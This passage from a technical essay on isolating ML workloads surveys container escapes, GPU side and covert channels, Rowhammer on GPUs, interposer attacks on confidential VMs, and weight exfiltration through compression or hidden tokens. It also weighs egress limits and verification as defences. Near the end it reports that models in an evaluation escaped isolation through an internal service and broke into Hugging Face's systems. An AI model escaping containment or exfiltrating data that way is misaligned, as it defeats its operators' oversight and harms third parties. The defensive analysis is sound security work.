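The argument over kernels is mostly about p, but the difference in n can be much larger. Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) found this in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, when they used the 2024 toolkit flaw on two platforms before it was public. On Replicate, the host held the password to the central queue, so escaping one container gave access to other customers' prompts and results. Wiz had earlier reached the same kind of target through the shared network, and the fixes for that route did not protect it from an attacker on the host.

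On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, the host held powerful credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines, which the researchers could have used to reach customers' models, source code and secrets across the cluster. The flaw was the same in both cases, and what the attacker could do next depended on which credentials the operator had left on the host.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that an attack succeeds against containers 4% of the time and against virtual machines 1% of the time. Each host serves 20 of the cluster's 10,000 tenants.

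| | Host holds credentials for the whole cluster | Host holds nothing useful beyond its own tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | 400 tenants exposed per attempt | 0.8 |
| Virtual machines | 100 | 0.2 |

Moving from containers to virtual machines reduces the expected harm by a factor of 4, and removing the cluster credentials reduces it by a factor of 500. Both are worth doing, but an operator who can do only one should normally remove the credentials.

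The formula is too optimistic because the hosts in a cluster usually run the same software, so an attacker who can escape once can often do it again on other hosts. If the platform lets a customer start jobs on hundreds of hosts, n grows with each host until somebody notices the attack. Operators can slow the attacker down by keeping each customer's jobs on a few machines.

Giving each tenant its own virtual machine affects both how often the boundary breaks and how far an attacker then gets, which is a better argument for it than the size of the kernel. Supporters of gVisor can accept this too, since gVisor runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. The two sides then disagree only about whether to separate one tenant's jobs with a second virtual machine or something lighter.

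### Data that could settle the dispute

Cloud providers could settle most of the questions about how often each type of boundary breaks, and how far attackers then get, by publishing their incidents. For hardened containers, gVisor, microVMs and virtual machines with a GPU, they would need to report how many escapes they confirmed and how many hours of customers' code they ran, so that large providers don't look dangerous simply because of their size. For each incident, they would also need to report whether a fix was already available and how far the attacker got, since an escape that reaches one job is less serious than one that reaches a host or a whole cluster.

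Competitions could provide some of the same information sooner. Their prizes are a poor guide to difficulty, because each sponsor sets its own. Wiz received $30,000 for a container escape and Kim received $250,000 for an escape from KVM, but this gap is weak evidence that virtual machines are much harder to break, especially since Vercel paid only $50,000 for PwnEscape. A fair contest would offer the same prize for each type of boundary, use identical servers with production settings, and include jobs that use a GPU. The organizers would also publish how much time the unsuccessful teams had spent. If containers and gVisor survived about as long as microVMs, it would be hard to justify a separate kernel for every job.

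## What leaks through shared hardware

A hypervisor can work as designed and still let information pass between two tenants, because their virtual machines may run on the same processor, memory chips and GPU. When one tenant's program fills a shared cache, the other's program slows down, and the slowdown reveals something about what the first program did. This leak doesn't violate a hypervisor's guarantees, because Popek and Goldberg's theorem excludes timing.

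A covert channel of the kind Lampson described needs a cooperating program inside the victim's environment. In a side channel, the attacker infers information from how the victim's program uses the hardware, without that program's cooperation. Side channels usually reveal less than covert channels. Covert channels concern a machine learning team mainly because code hidden in model files and packages could use them to keep sending data after the operator has blocked network access.

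Supporters of containers cite both kinds of leak as evidence that a virtual machine isolates tenants less completely than its advocates suggest. The usual answer is that an operator can avoid most of these leaks by keeping tenants on separate chips.

### Caches between virtual machines

In 2017 Clémentine Maurice and colleagues showed how well Lampson's slowdown channel works in a commercial cloud by running two cooperating programs in separate virtual machines on one of Amazon's servers. The processor's cores shared a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. The sender either pushed the receiver's data out of the cache or left it there, and the receiver timed its own reads to tell which.

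Other programs constantly disturb a cache, so the researchers added error-correcting codes. They sent more than 45 kilobytes per second without errors, enough to run a remote login session between two machines with no network connection to each other.

The attacker needed to run code in both virtual machines, and both had to be on the same processor. The machines communicated through the cache, which the cores share by design, so a software update cannot remove this channel. A provider can instead reserve part of the cache for each tenant, on processors that support it, or give each tenant its own processor. The experiment shows that two virtual machines can communicate against the operator's wishes, but not that one can read another tenant's data without that tenant's cooperation.

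### Three ways to share a GPU

Time-slicing gives each program the whole GPU in turn. The scheduling tools examined in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) use turns of 250 milliseconds by default. A program's data can stay in the GPU's memory while the program waits, so several tenants' data may sit side by side in the same memory chips.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits some of the company's server cards into partitions that run at the same time. Each partition has its own compute units, slices of the main cache, memory controllers and connections between them. NVIDIA describes the partitions as isolated throughout the memory system.

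Virtual machines that share a card through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) each run their own copy of the driver. A manager program in the hypervisor gives every guest a fixed part of the card's memory, and the guests take turns on the compute units. An operator can also give a guest a MIG partition through vGPU.

| | What it divides | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Time on the card | All caches, the memory chips and usually the host's GPU driver |
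| MIG | Compute units, main cache, memory controllers | Some smaller hardware structures; also the driver, if the tenants are in containers |
| vGPU | Memory, and time on the compute units | Caches that keep their contents between turns, and the manager program |

NVIDIA also offers Multi-Process Service, a mode that runs several users' programs at once as if they were one. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, warn against using it for tenants who distrust each other, because it does not separate their memory addresses. Many earlier demonstrations of GPU leaks relied on this mode, so they are poor evidence about leaks in properly run clouds.

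### What time-slicing leaves behind

In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Junyi Wei and colleagues spied on a neural network while it trained on a time-sliced GPU. Their program read the GPU's performance counters whenever its turn came. The readings depended partly on what the network had just been doing, and the researchers used a model trained on such readings to recover the sequence of the network's layers and many of the layers' settings. This reveals the network's design, though not its weights, and a company may want to keep that design secret.

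The attacker had to share the GPU, read its performance counters, and practise beforehand on known networks. NVIDIA had restricted the counters to administrators in 2019, after an earlier attack, so an ordinary user on a correctly configured machine cannot read them. Programs sharing the GPU still affect each other, however, and an attacker can try to measure the effect by timing its own work.

A more serious leak exposed data directly rather than through timing. Some GPUs did not clear local memory, a small working memory, between programs. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) read the leftover data to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, they recovered about 5.5 megabytes each time their program ran, which added up to 181 megabytes for each query to a seven-billion-parameter model.

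The leftover data included the input to the model's last layer. The victim was using a public model, so the researchers already had that layer's weights and could repeat its calculation to get the text. An attacker needed only permission to run ordinary programs on the same GPU, and the attack code could be fewer than ten lines. The attack worked across containers, and the victim had almost no way to notice it.

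Sorensen and Khlaaf confirmed the flaw in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it in some Imagination products. By February 2024, Apple and Qualcomm had fixed some devices, Imagination had released a fix, and AMD was still working on one. NVIDIA and Arm said their current GPUs were unaffected. Earlier researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA cards, even between virtual machines, which may be why NVIDIA's newer cards clear this memory.

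LeftoverLocals exposed a language model's answers, which makes it worse for users than almost any of the timing leaks. It is also the easiest to prevent, because the GPU maker only has to wipe the memory between programs.

### Leaks between MIG partitions

A GPU has its own page tables and keeps recent address translations in three levels of small caches. Zhang and colleagues found that MIG did not divide the last level between partitions, so a program in one partition could push out another's entries and slow that partition's memory accesses.

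The researchers built a covert channel from this and tested it on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG partitions. The channel carried up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy, and more than 25,000 while the tenants were training neural networks. In a preliminary test, they also used the cache as a side channel to identify, without error, which of six machine learning frameworks a neighbour was running.

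The covert channel requires a sender inside the victim's partition, such as code hidden in a software package. At 31,000 bits per second, the sender could transmit a 256-bit encryption key in less than a hundredth of a second. Sending the 112 billion bits of a model with seven billion 16-bit weights would take about six weeks. Credentials are therefore at much greater risk than the weights of a large model. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA in October 2022 and built their own defence, but had not heard of a fix when they published.

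Dividing a cache does not always stop it from leaking either. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues used memory barriers to attack the main cache, which MIG does divide. Memory barriers are instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations have finished.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes two more leaks on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that joins an Arm processor to a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly, and hardware counters record how often it reads each region. After 256 reads, the driver moves the page into the GPU's own memory to make later reads faster. All MIG partitions share the 256 counters and, on this system, the driver. A spy can therefore learn about its neighbour by watching whether its own pages move and how long the move takes.

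As covert channels, the counters carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, and the delays about 8,100 with 4%, although the delay channel worked in only about half of the runs. The side channels revealed more about ordinary use:

- The spy identified which of 20 language models a neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy. When the researchers trained their classifier at one provider and tested it at another, accuracy fell to 72%, still far above the 5% that guessing would give.
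- It estimated the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, with an average error of 4.6. This test covered 20 prompts to one small model, which handled them one at a time. A busy service that processes many users' prompts together would probably be much harder to read.
- It recognised programs that a neighbour ran only on the processor, with up to 89% accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks.

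The spy needed a MIG partition on the same module but no special rights. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider the leak a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack does not require a shared link. They suggest dividing the counters among partitions, which would require new hardware, and separating each partition's work in the driver.

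The delay leak is stronger evidence against containers than against virtual machines. NVIDIA's vGPU does not support Arm processors, so the researchers put their tenants in containers that shared one driver. Separate guest drivers might have removed the delays, although the researchers suspect that similar delays could appear in the vGPU manager. The counters are part of the hardware, so giving each tenant a virtual machine would not by itself give each one separate counters.

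### A side channel between virtual machines

Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, tested virtual machines directly. They describe their work as the first side-channel attack on the virtual GPUs that clouds offer. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found no cloud using vGPU to share cards between tenants, but by 2026 Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr all sold vGPU virtual machines.

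Guests with virtual GPUs take turns on the compute units, which rules out any channel that depends on two programs competing for them. But the address-translation caches keep their contents between turns, so a malicious guest can fill them during one turn and check on its next which entries the victim has displaced.

The researchers used this pattern to recognise web pages that the user of a virtual desktop had opened, with up to 91% accuracy. They also detected opponents in the game *Counter-Strike 2* whom the player could not yet see. The attacker had full control of its own virtual machine, which any customer has, and had to share a card with the victim.

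NVIDIA decided that this was not a bug, but said that newer GPUs would isolate the translation caches better. The study shows that separate virtual machines are not enough to isolate tenants who share a GPU. It is weaker evidence about machine learning, because both victims were rendering graphics, and a language model uses memory quite differently.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

Shared memory chips can also let one tenant damage another's data. They store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program activates one row often enough, charge can leak from the rows beside it and change their bits. This effect, known as Rowhammer, has been a problem in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. Lin and colleagues were the first to produce it on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight bit flips in the four blocks of memory they tested, but one flip was enough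 to ruin a model.

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format with a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction m, so that

w = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024).

The highest bit of the exponent is worth 16. Changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. That one weight can then outweigh everything else in its layer. The accuracy of the image-recognition model ResNet50 dropped from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flipping bits in the fraction had almost no effect.

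The attacker had to share a time-sliced card with the victim and use a memory manager that quickly passed freed memory to the next program, so that the victim's weights landed next to the attacker's memory rows. Error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra bits to repair memory errors, also had to be off. The researchers found no bit flips on an A100, a server card with a different type of memory.

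NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, and AMD likewise pointed owners of its cards to the feature in *GPUHammer*, its notice about the attack. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%.

In August 2026 the same laboratory published a stronger attack that undermined this advice. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off. ECC on these cards can repair one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two. With three wrong bits, it may "repair" the data to a wrong value without warning. The researchers found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three.

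On an A6000 with ECC on, the GPUThor attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each forced a reset that stopped every program on the card. After about four days of preparation, it also gave an ordinary user's program administrator access to the host. The researchers demonstrated this takeover with ECC on only on the A6000, with no other tenant present, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that it works on all four cards with ECC on. The cloud provider that rented them the other three cards did not let them enable ECC.

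According to OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, NVIDIA now advises combining ECC with a working IOMMU, watching for memory errors, and using data-centre cards where security matters most. A driver update alone does not solve the problem. The IOMMU blocked one version of the takeover, but Lin and colleagues report that another, based on a triple flip, succeeded with the IOMMU on.

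The takeover is still a reason to prefer passthrough to a shared driver. In the experiment, the GPU driver ran in the host's kernel. With passthrough, the same steps should only give the attacker administrator access to a virtual machine they already rent, though nobody has published a test of this.

Bit flips threaten another tenant only if the attacker and that tenant have data in the same block of memory. MIG assigns whole memory channels to each partition and confidential computing assigns whole GPUs, so Lin and colleagues concluded that their attack cannot reach another tenant in either setting. The stronger attack also produced no flips on the cards the researchers tested that have high-bandwidth memory, the type used for most large training jobs.

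### Physical attacks on encrypted memory

A confidential VM is supposed to protect a tenant from the operator, but the operator can physically open the server. In autumn 2025, three groups of researchers put small circuit boards, called interposers, between the processor and a memory module. Each group needed physical access to the machine and control of its software.

| Attack | Memory type and cost of the equipment | What the researchers obtained |
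|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4; about $50 | Unencrypted data from Intel's SGX enclaves, and a way around attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4; under $1,000 | The key with which an SGX processor signs its attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, which current servers use; under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel's SGX and TDX, and a secret key from a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP |

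These processors encrypt memory with a fast method that always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded the encrypted traffic, looked for repetitions, and used them to recover the secret key. Battering RAM instead redirected memory requests after the machine had started and passed its checks, so the processor read or overwrote protected data in the wrong place.

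Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks of this kind, and recommended physical security for the servers. They did not promise a fix for existing processors. Their response fits poorly with how companies sell the technology. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for NVIDIA's confidential GPUs allows the attacker physical access to the host and excludes only sophisticated attacks, such as opening a chip's package, which is much more complicated than using a $50 circuit board on a memory module.

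Losing a signing key is worse than losing one machine's data. With an extracted signing key, an attacker can forge an approved attestation report on an ordinary, unprotected computer and obtain the key to a model's weights from the key server. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, because a customer can no longer be sure that the virtual machine controlling the GPU is protected. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after it learns of the theft.

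A customer therefore needs evidence of where the processor is, as well as what it has loaded. A large cloud provider can vouch that the machines are in its guarded buildings, but the customer is then trusting the operator again. Manifold's system is weaker here because anonymous owners keep the computers and can take their time opening them. Confidential VMs are still useful against an intruder who takes over the host remotely or an administrator who never enters the data centre, but they offer much weaker protection against an owner willing to tamper with the hardware.

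### Giving each tenant a whole GPU or server

The simplest remedy for most of these leaks is to stop sharing hardware. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers advise against putting tenants who distrust each other on the same card. How much this helps depends on whether the tenant gets a whole GPU or a whole server.

| Leak | Own GPU in a shared server | Own server |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's caches and counters | Closed | Closed |
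| Bit flips in another tenant's GPU data | Closed | Closed |
| The processor's caches | Open, unless the provider divides them | Closed |
| Links between GPUs | Open, unless the provider separates them | Closed, unless the links run between servers |
| Data left for the next tenant | Open, unless the provider wipes it | Open, unless the provider wipes it |
| An operator with physical access | Open | Open |

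Links between GPUs are the weak point of the middle column. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) describes covert and side channels between two GPUs in the same machine, and *NVBleed* (2025) traces leaks to the timing of traffic on NVLink itself. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, reports a covert channel between two GPUs that runs at four megabytes per second. This channel is about a thousand times faster than the one between MIG partitions and would transmit the seven-billion-weight model in about an hour.

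That channel works only if one GPU can reach the other's memory over the link. A provider that gives each guest its own GPUs should also divide the links among the guests, as NVIDIA's Fabric Manager allows. If the links have to stay connected, *Spy in the GPU-box* recommends watching their traffic for unusual patterns. Nazaraliyev and colleagues add that an attack based on congestion has to fill the link, which gets harder as links get faster.

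Guests with separate GPUs may still share the PCIe connections between the cards and the processor. Jin and colleagues mention PCIe as a known channel that works only when both tenants are active at once. Virtual GPUs that take turns are therefore safe from it, but two guests with their own cards are often active at the same time.

A whole server is the better choice for a company training a valuable model, and large training jobs usually fill whole servers anyway. It is harder to justify for small jobs that use a fraction of a card. An operator who has to share GPUs for such jobs can reduce the harm by restricting each card to one customer's jobs, similar to what gVisor's supporters recommend for kernels.

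### Experiments that could settle the dispute

No study described here extracted another tenant's weights or prompts from a virtual machine with its own GPU. The strongest results come from containers, shared GPUs, or pairs of cooperating programs. This suggests that virtual machines with GPU passthrough isolate tenants better, but it may also reflect which setups researchers have tested, since time on a shared GPU is cheaper to rent than a server full of GPUs.

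A direct test would place an attacker and a victim in separate virtual machines on current hardware, with the victim serving a language model to many users at once. It would measure how much of the prompts, answers or weights the attacker recovers in a day when the two share a card, when they use separate cards in one server, and when they use separate servers. If separate cards leaked no more than separate servers, most tenants would have little reason to pay for a whole machine.

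NVIDIA could shorten the search for leaks by publishing a list of every structure that tenants share under MIG and vGPU. Researchers found the undivided translation cache and the shared counters only through long experiments, and customers cannot tell how many other structures they share. For confidential VMs, independent researchers need to test whether they can still extract an attestation key from the next generation of processors with an interposer. Until they have tried and failed, a customer who fears the machine's owner should not rely on attestation alone.

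## What leaves through the connections that stay open

If code inside a virtual machine can send a company's data out, an attacker can steal the data without escaping the machine. Almost every machine learning job has a connection that allows this, because it has to fetch inputs and deliver results. Supporters of containers and user-space kernels argue that operators should secure these connections first, and that a stronger virtual machine adds little while they stay open. Supporters of virtual machines reply that rules on outbound traffic work only if the attacker cannot reach the software that enforces them.

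### The routes a job needs

| Route | Why the job needs it | What hostile code could send out | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage | To read training examples | Private data, copied to a place the attacker can read | Read-only access to one folder |
| Package servers | To install software | Small pieces of data hidden in requests | Installing all packages before the job starts |
| Logs and monitoring | To show engineers progress and errors | Passwords or private data written into messages | Fixed formats and size limits |
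| Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training | To resume after a failure | All of the weights | Storage inside the secure network, and approval for any copy that leaves it |
| The model's public interface | To answer users | Weights or other users' data hidden in answers | Limits on volume, and checks on the answers |

An operator can close most of these routes for a training job. If the packages and data are in place before the job starts, it needs no internet connection, only somewhere to store its logs and checkpoints. A public chatbot needs an open connection because it has to send responses to users the operator doesn't know.

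### How operators narrow each route

The safest default is to block all network access except to the destinations the job needs. A proxy outside the sandbox can enforce this list of exceptions, called an allowlist. NVIDIA's AI Red Team also recommends that sandboxes look up internet addresses only through trusted name servers, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

The Red Team would let a developer approve other connections by hand, but warns that people who see many requests start approving them without reading them. It therefore recommends a precise allowlist, which keeps requests rare, and a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that no individual can override. Each approval should cover only one connection.

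An allowlist controls where data can go but not who can read it there. Anyone can open an account on a large storage or code-hosting service, so a rule that permits the whole service also permits an attacker's account. The operator has to limit the rule to its own account, and preferably to one folder.

Read-only access to the training data prevents the job from leaving stolen data in the same folder for somebody to collect later, which was one of Lampson's examples. It also prevents hidden code from poisoning the data for the next job.

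Credentials are safer outside the virtual machine. The job sends its request to a proxy, which adds the key or token and forwards the request to the storage service. Hidden code can still read whatever the proxy will fetch while the job is running, but it cannot steal the token and use it later from another computer. The Red Team recommends a similar arrangement for coding agents. If a job has to hold a credential itself, the credential should expire soon and give access only to what that job needs.

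A person or a program can review outputs before they leave the isolated environment. Review works well for small, structured outputs such as a table of error rates, although even a test score can leak a little about the test's answers. It works badly for a file of model weights, because nobody can tell by inspecting billions of numbers whether some of them encode a customer's records.

### Stolen credentials on machine learning platforms

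The thefts of models and datasets that Hawkins and Thompson describe are good evidence that credentials deserve this attention, because the thief needs only a valid key or token. Each theft starts with an ordinary lapse. A data scientist falls for a phishing message, someone leaves a key in public code, or malware steals a token from an engineer's computer. The thief doesn't have to escape from a container or a virtual machine, because the platform delivers the files to whoever holds the credential.

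*Becoming the Trainer* (Hawkins, 2025) extended the work to Amazon's SageMaker and to MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking training runs and storing models. The notebooks where engineers write training code, and the machines that run it, may contain credentials for other systems. Someone who can write to the model storage can also replace a model with one containing hidden code that runs when the company deploys the model. An attacker with a stolen credential can therefore get into a virtual machine as well as take data from it.

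Most of the protections Hawkins recommends are cheap, including expiring tokens, no plain-text passwords in notebooks, restricted access to the underlying storage, and a check that stored models have not changed. Companies should also delete old model files so that they cannot be stolen.

Detection is harder, because a thief makes the same requests as an engineer. Monitoring software has to look for unusual sequences of requests, such as one account listing every model and then downloading the files. Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting such attacks, and Hawkins has since published some for Azure Machine Learning and SageMaker.

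Demonstrations by IBM's team, which sells simulated attacks, show that a stronger virtual machine would make no difference once an attacker has a credential. A confidential VM can help, but only if the stolen credential does not also control the server that holds the decryption key. The demonstrations start with the attacker already holding a credential, so they do not show how often real companies are attacked this way.

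### The arithmetic of an egress limit

Since any of these controls can fail, some operators also limit how fast data can leave. The time needed to send S bits at a rate of R bits per second is

T = S / R.

One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), sending them out takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

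| Secret | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| Answers to a hidden test | 1 megabyte | Less than a thousandth of a second | 8 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | Less than a millionth of a second | Less than a thousandth of a second |

Egress limits protect large secrets but are nearly useless for small ones. At the slower rate, the company's security staff have 93 days to notice the theft of the weights, but only eight seconds to notice the theft of the test answers. To make the answers take as long to steal as the weights, the operator would have to limit traffic to one bit per second, and a log message of a hundred characters would then take over 13 minutes to send.

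An idea can leak in even less data than test answers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable training technique. They recommend dividing such knowledge among people and systems so that few hold all of it. The same approach suits test answers and credentials, which are safest on a machine that the untrusted job cannot reach.

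A limit also has to cover the whole data centre. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server may send 1 Mbit/s, together they can send 10 Gbit/s, which is enough to transfer the terabyte of weights in 13 minutes.

### Compressed weights

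The 93-day figure assumes that the thief sends the weights at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how much smaller a thief could make them. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately, whereas a thief can repair a damaged copy later with extra training.

The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, where models commonly use 16. After they trained it further on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. They estimate that thieves could compress models 16 to 100 times with little loss.

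At 1 Mbit/s, compressing the terabyte 16 times reduces the theft from 93 days to less than six, and compressing it 100 times reduces it to about 22 hours. This greatly changes the odds of catching the thief. If the chance of detection is p each day, the theft succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᵀ,

where T is now in days. Suppose that p is 5%, an invented figure. An attacker who needs 93 days succeeds less than 1% of the time, while one who needs six days succeeds about 74% of the time.

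The evidence for the higher compression rates is thinner. A model with seven billion weights, which received much less repair training, scored only 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight on the knowledge test, where random guessing scores 25%. The researchers suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might compress by a factor of 160, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not from how well a repaired model performed. An operator should still plan for a factor of 16, because the consequences of being wrong are serious.

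Brown and colleagues also tested defences and preferred a hidden watermark in the weights. It adds little overhead and helps the owner trace a stolen copy, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A limit of 1 Mbit/s allows about 11 gigabytes a day. That may be enough for a training cluster that sends out only logs and results, but Rinberg and colleagues note that companies serving models often need to send hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controls the server can hide pieces of the weights in answers sent to accounts they have set up, so the traffic looks normal in volume and format.

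Their defence relies on how a language model generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers. If the operator fixes the seed from which the server generates those numbers, an honest server's output is almost fully determined. Only small rounding differences between computers can change a token.

A separate, trusted server recomputes each step and checks whether an honest server would plausibly have picked the same token. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of its tokens, and the check exposes all but the most cautious changes. Checking an answer takes less work than generating it, because the trusted server already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel.

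On a model with 30 billion weights, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The check is still worth having, but an attacker who first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size would need only about 12 days, and the security team would have to find the attacker in that time.

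The method also depends on the checking server not being compromised, so that server needs its own strong isolation. The method cannot detect a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour, and it does not stop customers from copying a model by training another one on its answers.

A provider can also lower the limit by making honest traffic smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text compresses very well, so a provider could compress answers before they leave and allow less traffic. For the most capable models, the paper suggests that a weaker model outside the secure area could write the full text, while the stronger model inside only answers its questions in a few bits. The proposal assumes that weights are harder to compress than text, and Brown and colleagues' results make that less certain.

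### Anthropic's limits and RAND's security levels

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced egress limits, which cap the rate at which data can leave, for the environments that hold its models' weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them preliminary and more experimental than most of the company's other new security measures. Anthropic wants the limits low enough that an attacker who has deeply compromised its systems would struggle to remove the weights before anyone noticed. The company doesn't disclose the current rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

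To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out which data were leaving its systems and why, and this early work made unusual traffic easier to detect. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to weights, and that access expires automatically. It may eventually move weights to networks with no outside connection.

The security standard behind these measures does not cover attacks by state-backed groups that target Anthropic specifically, or by insiders who can get access to systems that process weights. These attackers are the most likely to have the patience for a slow theft, so the limits are not yet evidence that a company can stop them.

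*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels for protecting weights. The first two cover attacks by amateurs and opportunistic professionals. The other three set increasingly strict requirements for how data leave.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
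| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits the output rate, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

RAND reported a "heated debate" over output limits among the experts it interviewed. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to normal service. Both can be right about different systems. A laboratory can strictly limit the output of a training cluster, but a popular service that sends out images and video needs so much capacity that a thief could hide a model in the outgoing traffic.

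RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024, and researchers have since turned to how a company might reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for serving models at that level. The design separates the system into parts and connects them with data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A diode can let questions in without letting the model reply over the same link. The answers still need a separate way out, and that path still needs limits and checks.

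Official standards are at an earlier stage. In July, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The agenda of a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on detailed requirements for SL5.

### Does the strength of the virtual machine still matter?

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an evaluation that the company had meant to isolate reached the internet in July 2026 through an internal service they had permission to use, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Under Lampson's rule, that service should have been either trustworthy or also confined.

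The incident supports those who want operators to secure connections first, though OpenAI's response gives some support to the other side. The company has added network controls so that one compromised job or service should not be enough to reach the internet, and it is moving model-written code into more isolated sandboxes.

The best argument for a strong virtual machine is that it protects the egress controls. On a container host, the shared kernel usually enforces the network rules, and the proxy that holds the credentials may run on the same machine. An attacker who takes over that kernel can remove the rules and take any credentials on the machine. When the host enforces the rules from outside a virtual machine, as at Vercel, taking over the guest's kernel is not enough to remove them.

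An operator can get much of this benefit without changing the sandbox by using a separate machine to enforce the limit and hold the credentials. A container escape would then still expose the other jobs on the host, but it would not raise the limit. RAND's requirement for hardware limits at SL4 follows the same logic.

Confidential VMs make egress control harder because the operator can count the bytes that leave but cannot read encrypted traffic. Any program that reviews outputs therefore has to run inside the attested software. The customer must trust that program with the data, and the operator must rely on it to stop a theft.

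If an operator's jobs can contact the whole internet, restricting that access is almost certainly more urgent than replacing containers with virtual machines. The strength of the isolation boundary matters more after that, because attackers have fewer easy ways out.

### A trial with dummy secrets

A controlled trial could measure how much protection the boundary adds. The organisers would put three worthless but realistic secrets in or near a job: a terabyte of random weights, a megabyte of test answers, and a credential for an empty storage account. They would run the same job in a hardened container, in gVisor, in a microVM and in a confidential VM, with the same permitted connections and egress limit. Professional testers would control the code inside for a month, and the organisers would record what got out, by which route, and how long the security staff took to notice.

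If the testers stole the same secrets by the same routes every time, operators should spend their money on egress controls. If they regularly disabled the limit from containers but not from virtual machines, a separate kernel would be worth paying for, even for companies with well-controlled networks. Some companies may already have part of the answer, because RAND's SL4 requires them to try to steal their own weights.

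Developers could also publish the size of each major model's weights after strong compression and the most data its servers may send out in a day. Dividing the size by the daily limit gives the shortest time in which a thief could copy the model out over the network. If that time is shorter than the developer usually takes to detect an intruder, the limit is too high.

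## Keeping test data away from the people and programs that train models

Egress limits do little to protect test answers, which are small enough to leak in seconds. An evaluator therefore has to keep the answers away from both untrusted programs and the people who build the model. Developers who have seen the questions may tune a model to them without meaning to. If the questions get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may memorise the answers, and its score then overstates how well it handles new cases.

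In a blind evaluation, developers hand over their program and never see the test data. Keeping that data secret is a hard version of Lampson's confinement problem, because the untrusted program has to read the data and the evaluator wants to publish something about the result.

### How much contamination changes a score

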